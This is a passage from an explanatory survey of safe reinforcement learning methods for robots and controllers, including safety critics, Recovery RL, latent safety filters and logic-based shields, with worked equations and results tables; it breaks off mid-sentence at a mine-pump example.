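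$$k < \frac{\ln(p/\varepsilon_{\text{risk}})}{\ln(1/\gamma_{\text{risk}})}.$$

The discount and the threshold therefore set the safety margin together. If the designers raise the discount to 0.9 and leave the threshold at 0.3, the override for a crash that is certain to happen begins eleven steps ahead instead of five. Raising the threshold to 0.55 brings this back to five steps, but a crash with probability one half would then no longer trigger the override at all, because its risk is only 0.45 even one step ahead.

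At the original threshold, the filter also allows an action that has a one-in-three chance of causing a collision on the next step, because the action's risk is only 0.27. A lower threshold would block it, but would also make the robot turn back sooner everywhere else.

The constraint changes during training. New collisions raise the risk estimates around them, while better driving lowers the estimates because they depend on what the agent will do next. If the robot learns to brake within two steps, for example, the estimated risk of driving towards the door from three steps away falls to almost zero, and the robot may go closer than before. This is usually an improvement, but it means that an action forbidden because of a crash early in training can be permitted later.

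### Recovery RL

In Recovery RL, the *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and a *recovery policy* learns only to reduce the critic's risk estimate. If the task policy proposes an action above the threshold, the robot takes an action from the recovery policy instead:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

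An untrained critic's risk estimates do not reflect where doors or walls are, so Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the task began. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with a gripper, they guided the agent towards a block and added noise to its movements when it came close, so that it was likely to knock something over. These recordings do not need to show how to do the task. They stay in the critic's training data while the robot adds its own experience.

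Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward at the door, and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the algorithm stores the transition with the executed action, the task policy learns the result of braking but not the result of proposing to drive forward, so it may keep proposing it indefinitely. Recovery RL therefore replaces the executed action with the proposed one in the task policy's training data. In that data, driving at the door leaves the robot standing still, which earns no reward. The critic and the recovery policy still train on the executed action because they have to predict what physically happens.

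The experiments covered six simulated tasks and a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. In the two extraction tasks, the agent had to lift a red block out from among others without tipping any over. The table gives the recorded data for each task, the settings for the version with a neural-network recovery policy, and how far ahead of an inevitable crash those settings trigger the override.

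| Task | Recorded transitions | Of these, violations | Discount, threshold | Override begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 steps ahead |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 steps ahead |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 steps ahead |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 steps ahead |
| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 steps ahead |
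| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.65, 0.1 | 5 steps ahead |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55, 0.05 | 5 steps ahead |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the methods by the number of successes per violation during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The robot comparison rests on less evidence, because it included only three runs per method and two other methods, one of which ignored the constraints.

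The score leaves out the recorded violations, of which the surgical robot's data contained 649 before the count began. Most of the rival methods had the same recordings, so the comparison between those methods is fair, but the score understates the total damage. Deliberate collisions under supervision may well be gentler than accidental ones, but that would not help a robot that breaks at the first fall.

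In block extraction, Recovery RL did much worse without early training on the recordings, whereas freezing the critic and the recovery policy after that training reduced performance much less. The agent therefore learned most of the constraint from the staged collisions. The team could cut the recordings from 20,000 transitions to 1,000 and still get good results, but performance fell sharply below that. If violations made up the same share of the smaller set, it contained only about 18 violations. Relabelling mattered as much as the recordings, because without it the agent rarely completed the task.

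In the ordinary maze and in block extraction with no moving obstacle, between 83% and 98% of the violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had flagged the danger, but either too late or in a state where the recovery policy failed. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to flag any of them. In the extraction tasks, a recovery method that planned with a learned model of the environment did far better than a recovery policy trained directly on the critic.

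Recent work has put more effort into the recovery policy. In *SEVI* (2026), the recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries that human operators recorded on a real robot near the point of failure. It only has to bring the robot back to a safer state, where the task policy takes over again. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies from random starting states chosen to resemble the mistakes of a learning agent. These policies usually stabilised a simulated runner and Go1, a simulated quadruped, but were unreliable on Ant, another four-legged robot. Even the good results may overstate how well the policies work, because a learning agent can get into worse positions than the designers thought of, such as lying face down.

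### Overestimating risk on purpose

Recovery RL relies on recorded violations because a new critic makes mistakes. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start without such recordings and make the critic err on the side of caution. It learns by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

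$Q_C$ is the risk estimate, $D$ the replay buffer, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual learning target. The last term is ordinary critic training. The part in brackets lowers the estimate for actions already in the buffer and raises it for actions the current policy would choose, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects. If the robot has often driven slowly past the glass door and still prefers to, the two effects roughly cancel. If it begins to favour a fast turn it has never tried, only the increase applies, so the turn is treated as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe.

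The agent then draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. There is no recovery policy. The threshold changes after every round of training:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V_C\big),$$

where $\chi$ is the failure probability the designers tolerate per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, a failure rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.0002. If the rate was 5%, the threshold is negative, no action can pass, and the agent always takes the safest one it has drawn. A bad round therefore tightens the constraint at once.

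The critic also limits the policy during training, and each update may change the policy only slightly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use these restrictions to bound the failure probability of every new policy. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

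- $\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate. It shrinks as the number of samples grows.
- $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions. More overestimation makes the bound lower.
- $\delta$ is the largest average change allowed in one policy update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
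- $A_{\max}$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

If the overestimation is large enough to cancel the last term and the sampling error, the failure probability stays below $\chi$ throughout training. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 1,400 times $A_{\max}$. The only value of $A_{\max}$ that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee in advance is 2. $\Delta$ would then have to exceed 28, but it cannot be larger than 2 because the critic's output never exceeds 1. At this discount, the guarantee would hold only if $\delta$ were below about 0.00005, which permits only tiny updates.

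The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes is below the risk threshold, although the agent still acts when no action is. And it assumes that the critic overestimates risk on average, which a neural network trained on very few failures may not do.

The experiments support this. The five simulated tasks included steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. The method cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and reached a low rate sooner. But even with $\chi = 0$, the agent failed quite a few times at first, and the failure rate dropped below the specified limits only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's early errors, which their theory does not cover, and point out that an agent that learns about danger only from its own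 failures has to fail a few times.

Another way to build in caution is to train several critics and rely on the pessimistic ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does this for a simulated quadruped by averaging the worst estimates in the group. Its critics predict whether the robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps, so the designers set how far ahead the warning comes directly instead of through a discount.

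### Learning the limits themselves

A critic scores one action at a time, so the agent has to search for a safe alternative. In 2018, Pham and colleagues proposed a method called CERES, in which a neural network predicts the allowed actions directly. For a state $s$, it outputs the numbers in a set of linear limits $G_s x \le h_s$ on the action $x$. If the policy proposes $\tilde x$, the robot takes the nearest action within them:

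$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|x-\tilde x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_s x \le h_s.$$

Near the glass door, the network might output the limit "forward speed at most 0.2". A proposed speed of 0.5 then becomes 0.2, and the steering doesn't change. The override changes the action as little as possible, and a person can read the limit.

The network learns from safe and unsafe examples. A safe action should satisfy every limit, so its training loss is the largest amount by which it breaks any of them. An unsafe action should break at least one limit, so if it satisfies them all, its loss is the smallest margin by which it does. To stop the limits from contradicting each other, the network also predicts a point that always satisfies all of them.

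After a crash, only the last action is certain to have been unsafe. CERES labels an action safe if the agent survives for more than a set number of steps afterwards, which leaves the actions in between uncertain. To sort them, CERES puts the agent back into one of the states and lets a recovery policy try to survive. If the policy succeeds, the action that led to that state was safe, and so were all the earlier ones. If it fails several times, that action and all the later ones were unsafe. CERES tests the middle of the uncertain steps each time, which can halve the number left, so 16 uncertain steps need about four tests.

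This kind of test finds the real mistake far more directly than a discount does, but each failed test is another crash. It also requires returning the agent to a chosen state, moving at the right speed, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a physical room.

Pham and colleagues tested CERES only in simulated mazes. It helped most when the constraint network also received the distances to obstacles, while the policy received just the agent's own data and the target's position and could learn mainly to find the target. They compared rewards, which included a penalty for collisions, so the results do not show how many collisions the limits prevented.

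When the robot can pass a chair on the left or the right, linear limits also force the network to either forbid one of the safe sides or permit a collision. Any set of linear limits that allows both sides must allow the actions in between, including the one that hits the chair.

### A safety value inside a world model

CERES classifies an action as unsafe only if recovery fails afterwards, whereas the critic in Recovery RL averages over what the agent will probably do. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, formalizes CERES's approach by defining a state as unsafe if even the best possible actions cannot prevent a failure. Engineers traditionally needed equations for the robot's motion and a formula for the failure, such as a minimum distance to a wall, but no such formula exists for spilling sweets out of a bag.

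Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced both with learned models and called the result a *latent safety filter*. A robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, using images from two cameras. The system has four parts.

1. **A world model.** It compresses the camera images into a *latent state* $z$, a long list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state after an action. The team trained it on 1,300 recorded trajectories, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled the sweets.
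2. **A failure classifier.** People marked the images in which sweets had visibly spilled. The classifier $\ell(z)$ learned to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures.
3. **A safety value and a safety policy.** The value $V(z)$ is the classifier's output at the worst moment still to come, if the robot does its best to avoid failure. The safety policy chooses the actions that keep this worst moment as good as possible.
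4. **An override rule.** The world model predicts the latent state after the proposed action. If its safety value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the safety policy's action.

The safety value satisfies the equation

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. Suppose the arm holds the bag still and the classifier gives 1. If it lifts the bag sharply, the outputs will be 0.4 and then −1. If it lowers the bag, they will be 0.8 and then 0.9. The worst moments are −1 and 0.8, so the best choice is to lower the bag and the safety value is 0.8. Just after a sharp pull, the classifier may still give 1 because nothing has spilled yet. But if every action now leads to a spill, the value is already −1.

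Computing this exactly is impossible for such long lists of numbers, so the team approximated it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. To make the calculation settle on a single answer, they added a discount:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The arm spilled nothing during this stage because all the trials took place in the model's predictions, and nobody had to demonstrate a recovery. As with Recovery RL, the damage had already happened while the recordings were being made.

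Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, where they could calculate the correct answer. Working from images, the filter marked 0.3% of all states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe. Its safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states tested, all of which made avoidance possible. A similar filter that received the car's exact position did so from 246.

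In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recording, the safety value became negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

The team also trained a safety critic on the same world model and classifier, using an equation of the same form as Recovery RL's. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

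| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the critic's threshold prevented three more falls in 50 trials but almost stopped the arm from completing the task. The latent safety filter had only one fall fewer than the stricter critic, so its clearer advantage was letting the arm finish. One likely reason is that a safety value has a natural threshold at zero, which separates states from which the robot can still avoid failure from those where it cannot. A discounted probability has no such boundary, as the earlier examples with $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ showed. Even so, the team set the filter's threshold at 0.4 instead of zero to allow for errors, and a red block still fell in one trial in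 five.

On the real arm, the team used the filter with a policy trained on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy often spilled about 85% of the sweets. The filter reduced the number of trials with a spill by 63.6%. About a quarter of the trials still had a spill, but in all except one of those, less than 5% of the sweets fell out. A well-trained policy worked as well with the filter as without it.

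*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to use failure labels in such a system: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, as on the Skittles arm; helping to train the world model itself; and training a separate image encoder on the labels alone. All three depend on learned predictions, which can underestimate risk in unfamiliar situations or overestimate it so much that the system blocks safe actions.

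### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

An abrupt switch to the safety policy can prevent a spill but leave the task unfinished. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, using the same kind of bag and a policy that sometimes grasped it badly. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in the other 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm never lifted the bag in the other 62%.

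Their alternative looks for the action closest to the proposed one among those that do not let the safety value fall too quickly. If lifting diagonally is dangerous, the arm can drop the upward part of the movement and slide the bag along the table. The correction in CERES follows the same idea but uses linear limits instead of a learned safety value. The arm again spilled nothing and succeeded in 80% of the trials.

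The older safety value was unsuitable for such small corrections. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives almost the same high output for every safe state, then drops suddenly at the failure. The safety value has the same drop, so near it a slightly safer action scores no better than a riskier one. Without needing new labels, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues added a training term that keeps the classifier's output from changing too steeply. In a simulated car task, this reduced the largest jump between two steps by 86%.

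They also changed the data used to learn the safety value. Earlier filters learned it mostly from the safety policy's actions, which might never include grasping the bag, but were then used to evaluate a task policy that did grasp it. The new version used equal amounts of data from both policies. Without this mixture, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a test with a fixed lifting movement. Recovery RL partly avoids this mismatch because its critic learns from the actions the robot executes, which come from both policies. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same choice between abrupt and gradual overrides to a robot hand.

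### Changing the constraint with a picture

All the filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure. If someone puts a vase in the room, the designers have to label new images and retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the unwanted result while the robot is running.

The method replaces the failure classifier with a measure of similarity. A small extra network, the *projector*, turns each latent state into a shorter description that keeps what matters for failure, such as where objects lie on a table. The new margin is the negative similarity between the current state and the user's image $z_c$:

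$$\tilde\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\text{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

where $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z_c$ are the projected descriptions. During training, the algorithm draws random images from the recordings and treats each as a possible constraint. The safety value $V(z; z_c)$ therefore learns how different from any given image the robot can keep the scene. At run time, the robot carries out the proposed action if the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold $\delta$, and otherwise switches to the safety policy.

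To choose $\delta$, Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that the user would count as showing the same failure, and rank them from most to least similar. With 99 pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, $\delta$ comes from the 90th pair. A new pair of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of being at least as similar as the 90th. This procedure, called conformal prediction, requires no assumption about how the similarities are distributed. A lower tolerated miss rate makes the robot keep further away, and changing it needs no retraining. But the guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter acts on the learned safety value, which has its own errors, and Agrawal and colleagues assume these are small.

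On a simulated car with 50 constraint images, the flexible filter's safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92.4% of the starting states where that was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed area. However, the flexible filter misclassified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for the fixed filter. Without the projector, the flexible filter's error rate rose to 48%, so the world model's own measure of similarity was almost useless for safety.

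The team then had a real robot arm sweep chocolates across a table while keeping them out of a region shown in a picture. They compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. When they chose a new region between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. In 30 sweeps with different pictures, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time.

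In principle, the last camera image before the robot hit the glass door could become a constraint without any retraining. But AnySafe handles only images like those in the world model's training data, so a hazard that looks unlike anything in the recordings would still need new data. AnySafe's projector also needed labels for the positions of the objects. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the image with a written instruction, such as one to avoid hitting certain objects. It tests the filter on constraints that were absent from training, and checks whether the filter enforces only the constraints the user has named.

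## Explicit rules rebuilt from experience

A trained critic stores what it learned at the glass door in thousands of network weights. If it also stops the robot in an empty corridor, engineers can't trace the error to a single weight, and retraining the critic to fix it may change its estimates near the door. A written rule such as "stay 20 centimetres from the walls" is easier to manage because a person can read it, a program can check whether a planned movement would break it, and changing 20 to 30 leaves every other rule as it was. However, written rules only cover hazards that someone has written a rule for, which had not been done for the glass door.

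### Shielding

The best-known way to impose written rules on a learning agent is *shielding*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it from the formal verification of software and hardware. Before training starts, a program computes the shield from a specification and an abstraction. The specification states the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The *abstraction* is a simplified model of the environment that lists what could follow each action. It can leave out probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.

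Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. While the inlet valve is open, water also flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. Part of the specification reads

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

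$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $\wedge$ means "and". The last clause therefore requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A matching clause covers opening.

The program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the flow and the controller chooses the valve setting. It finds every state from which the controller can obey every rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of the fastest inflow add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres would stay below the forbidden level of 100, but a tank at 94 would reach it. The valve must also stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because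 closing it for three seconds could lower the level by 3 litres.

The numbers 93 and 4 follow from the rules and the flow rates, so nobody had to specify them, whereas a safety critic would have had to learn from overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a rule violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

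A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the action the agent has chosen. If it corrects actions, the learning algorithm can penalise the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward the corrected action earned, much like the relabelling in Recovery RL. Either way, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

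The team tested shields on grid worlds, the tank, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Every shield with a reported computation time took about two seconds or less to compute. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. In Seaquest, where intrinsic fear had left the catastrophe rate about the same, the shield made sure the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. But the rules covered only when to surface, so the shield did nothing about enemy submarines. The shield also read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

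Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that this is unavoidable. The model also has to be right, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit it, and the construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model allows, the shield would permit every action from then on.

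### Fitting the numbers in a rule

Designers often know what kind of rule they need but not the numbers in it. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the numbers while the policy trains. They write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. The rule "always stay at least $d$ from the obstacle" becomes

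$$\mathbf{G}\big(\lVert p_t-o\rVert \ge d\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$ and $o$ is the obstacle's position. The logic also gives every trajectory a score, its *robustness*, which for this rule is

$$\rho=\min_t\big(\lVert p_t-o\rVert-d\big).$$

A trajectory keeps the rule if its robustness is positive and breaks it if its robustness is negative. For example, if the robot comes no closer than 0.6 metres, the robustness is 0.2 when $d$ is 0.4 and −0.1 when $d$ is 0.7.

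Suppose an expert has labelled two trajectories as safe, with closest approaches of 0.9 and 0.6 metres, and two as unsafe, with closest approaches of 0.3 and 0.1 metres. Any $d$ between 0.3 and 0.6 separates the two groups. If the program picks 0.4, the robot may learn to pass the obstacle at 0.45 metres to save time. If the expert labels this trajectory unsafe, $d$ must be between 0.45 and 0.6. If the expert labels it safe, $d$ must be between 0.3 and 0.45. Labelling a trajectory that stays two metres away would not have narrowed the range. Training the policy alongside the rule therefore helps, because an agent seeking reward tends to move close to the current limit, where a label is most informative.

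With many unknown numbers, there is no single interval to narrow. The method instead looks for the values that minimise

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\text{safe trajectories that break the rule}}{\text{all safe trajectories}}+\frac{\text{unsafe trajectories that keep it}}{\text{all unsafe trajectories}}\right).$$

The search uses a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that Marco and colleagues used for motor current. A Lagrangian method then trains a policy under the fitted rule, counting each step that breaks it as one violation. The expert labels 50 trajectories from the new policy, the program fits the rule again, and the cycle repeats until enough of the new trajectories are safe.

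Yifru and Baheri tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, a robot circled between two invisible boundaries. In the second, it drove to a series of goals among eight round hazards in unknown positions. In the third, a two-legged runner, Half Cheetah, had an unknown speed limit. Each test began with 10 safe and 10 unsafe trajectories. The last three columns give, for the end of training, the average number of steps per episode that broke the true rule.

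| Environment | Numbers to learn | Rounds of labelling | No rule | True rule given | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 9 | 390.3 | 1.41 | 8.39 |
| Hazards | 16 | 17 | 48.8 | 4.9 | 24.3 |
| Half Cheetah | 1 | 6 | 957.6 | 1.67 | 0.62 |

These rounds correspond to roughly 470, 870 and 320 labels. None of the three policies averaged zero violations per episode, although Yifru and Baheri write that two of them reached zero. In the hazard task, the learned rule removed only about half of the violations.

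Because the rules are readable, anyone can see where they went wrong. In the circle task, the true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.00, and the learned ones were at −0.93 and 1.064, so the learned rule forbade a safe strip on the left and allowed a thin dangerous strip on the right. In the hazard task, the method placed one hazard 0.6 units from its real position. Each hazard has a radius of only 0.4, so the learned circle leaves most of the real one uncovered. This may explain why the agent with the learned rule earned more reward than the one with the true rule (16.5 against 11.5), since it could cut through hazards that its rule had misplaced.

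The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21, yet it classified every labelled trajectory correctly. It would have misclassified any runner with a top speed between the two values, so the data cannot have included one. Perfect accuracy on past trajectories therefore does not show that the limit is right.

The method is meant to use labels from a human expert, but in the experiments a program labeled each trajectory by checking it against the true rule. A person would make mistakes, especially on trajectories close to the limit. The designers also had to supply the form of the rule, including the number of hazards and their radius. If there were a ninth hazard, the method could account for it only by shifting the other eight.

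### Learning the model from falls

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a safety rule but no model of the environment. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the rule is $\mathbf{G}(\neg\text{pit})$, "never enter a pit". Some squares are slippery, so a step can carry the agent sideways. The first shield allows every move because there is no model yet of where each one leads. The method then repeats three steps.

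1. **Collect traces.** The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield. The system records each episode as a sequence of actions and observations. An observation contains only what matters for safety: the type of ground and which neighbouring squares are pits.
2. **Learn a model.** An algorithm called IOAlergia arranges all the traces so far in a tree, in which traces that begin the same way share a branch. It merges points in the tree if what follows them is statistically similar, and turns the frequencies of the outcomes into probabilities.
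3. **Build a shield.** For each action, a program calculates the probability of avoiding a pit for the next two steps if the agent then moves as safely as it can. The new shield blocks the action if this probability is less than 95% of the probability for the safest action.

Because the threshold is relative to the safest action, at least one action is always available. If the safest move has only a 60% chance of avoiding a pit, the shield allows every move with at least a 57% chance of avoiding it.

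During training, the model treats an action whose effect is unknown as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. The shield therefore cannot block the agent's first encounter with a new kind of hazard. Conservative safety critics instead treat untried actions as dangerous from the start. Tappler and colleagues do this only in the final shield, after training.

They ran 30 rounds in 24 grids, with three layouts in eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. In the *zigzag* layout, the direct path crosses slippery squares next to pits. At the fourth-smallest size, agents consistently fell into pits at first, with or without a shield. After about seven rounds, the shielded agents began to reach the goal and fall less often, while unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest zigzag grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably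 after 30 rounds. The *walls* layout gave similar results. In its largest grid, all 30 shielded runs had a reliable policy after about 18 rounds, which the unshielded runs did not achieve in 30 rounds.

The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest grids of either layout, or at any size in a third layout, whose pits lay further from the best paths. In the walls layout, Tappler and colleagues found that the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had squares, and that the benefit grew with the difference. This is probably because a small model merges many similar places, so a fall beside one icy pit counts as evidence about all the places merged with it. If the model is as large as the grid, the agent learns about each square more or less separately, as it would without a shield.

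Seven rounds are 7,000 episodes, so the agent probably fell thousands of times before the shield was of much use. Its observations already marked neighbouring pits, so it only had to learn the effects of movement. As with conservative safety critics, the agent has to experience some violations first, which Tappler and colleagues acknowledge. The method is therefore better suited to a simulator than to a real robot.

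### Limits that move with the evidence

Evidence about danger can come from ordinary measurements as well as from damage. A train driver, for example, can learn how well the brakes work by applying them gently. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that use such measurements. An expert writes a rule with a blank for each unknown quantity and proves once, before training, that the rule is safe whenever the blanks contain correct bounds. During operation, the system fills in each blank with the best bound it has.

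Suppose a train travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but a constant downhill slope may cancel up to half of that. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2(B-\bar f)},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $B$ the braking rate and $\bar f$ the upper bound on the effect of the slope. With $\bar f=0.5$, the train needs 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope cancels at most 0.1, it needs only 222 metres, so the shield can let it accelerate for longer.

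Real slopes vary along the track, and measurements are noisy. If $\omega_i$ is the effect measured at position $x_i$, the bound at the current position $x$ is

$$\bar f=\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, $k$ is the fastest rate at which the slope's effect can change along the track, and $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement noise. The factor $z_\varepsilon$ sets the margin so that the bound is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the margin is 0.56 for a single measurement but only 0.11 for 25 equally weighted ones. But averaging brings in measurements from further away, for which the $k|x-x_i|$ term is larger. The agent learns how to make this trade-off.

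Each new bound uses up its $\varepsilon$ from a fixed *error budget*, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When the budget runs out, the system stops updating the bounds and the shield keeps using the existing ones. Feng and colleagues prove that if the environment fits the expert's assumptions, the agent stays safe forever with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

The proof would fail if the agent could pick the measurements that happened to show the gentlest slope. So the program must choose the weights without seeing the measured values, and can use each measurement in only one control step.

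New measurements only relax the rule, because the system keeps whichever bound is tighter. Movement makes the rule stricter when the unknown quantity varies from place to place. As the train travels away from where it measured the slope, its bound on the slope loosens at a rate of $k$ times its speed, so the shield has to become stricter until the next useful measurement.

The team tested the method on two train tasks, a robot looking for a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft avoiding an intruder that might or might not follow standard avoidance rules. The table compares agents with no shield, a fixed shield that never updates its bounds, and an adaptive shield. The last three columns give the average return after training.

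| Task | Training crashes, no shield | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low noise | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, smooth tracks, high noise | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Aircraft with either kind of shield never crashed, during training or afterwards. The unshielded aircraft still crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 steps of testing. The risk budget was one in a thousand for the single hill. Elsewhere it was one in ten million per episode, so 10,000 episodes would carry a total risk of at most one in a thousand.

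The river task shows the drawback of a fixed shield most clearly. The robot didn't know where the bridge was, so it could never prove that a step across the river was safe, and it stayed on its bank. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge.

These results required an expert who could write a correct model and prove its safety. If the slope changed faster than $k$ allows, the bound could be wrong much more often than the budget permits, and the method would not correct $k$.

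### Repairing a rule after an assumption fails

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses mistakes of that kind. Its specifications use *GR(1)*, a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the system must keep as long as the assumptions hold. The restriction makes computing a shield fast enough to repeat during operation.

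Their first example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas:

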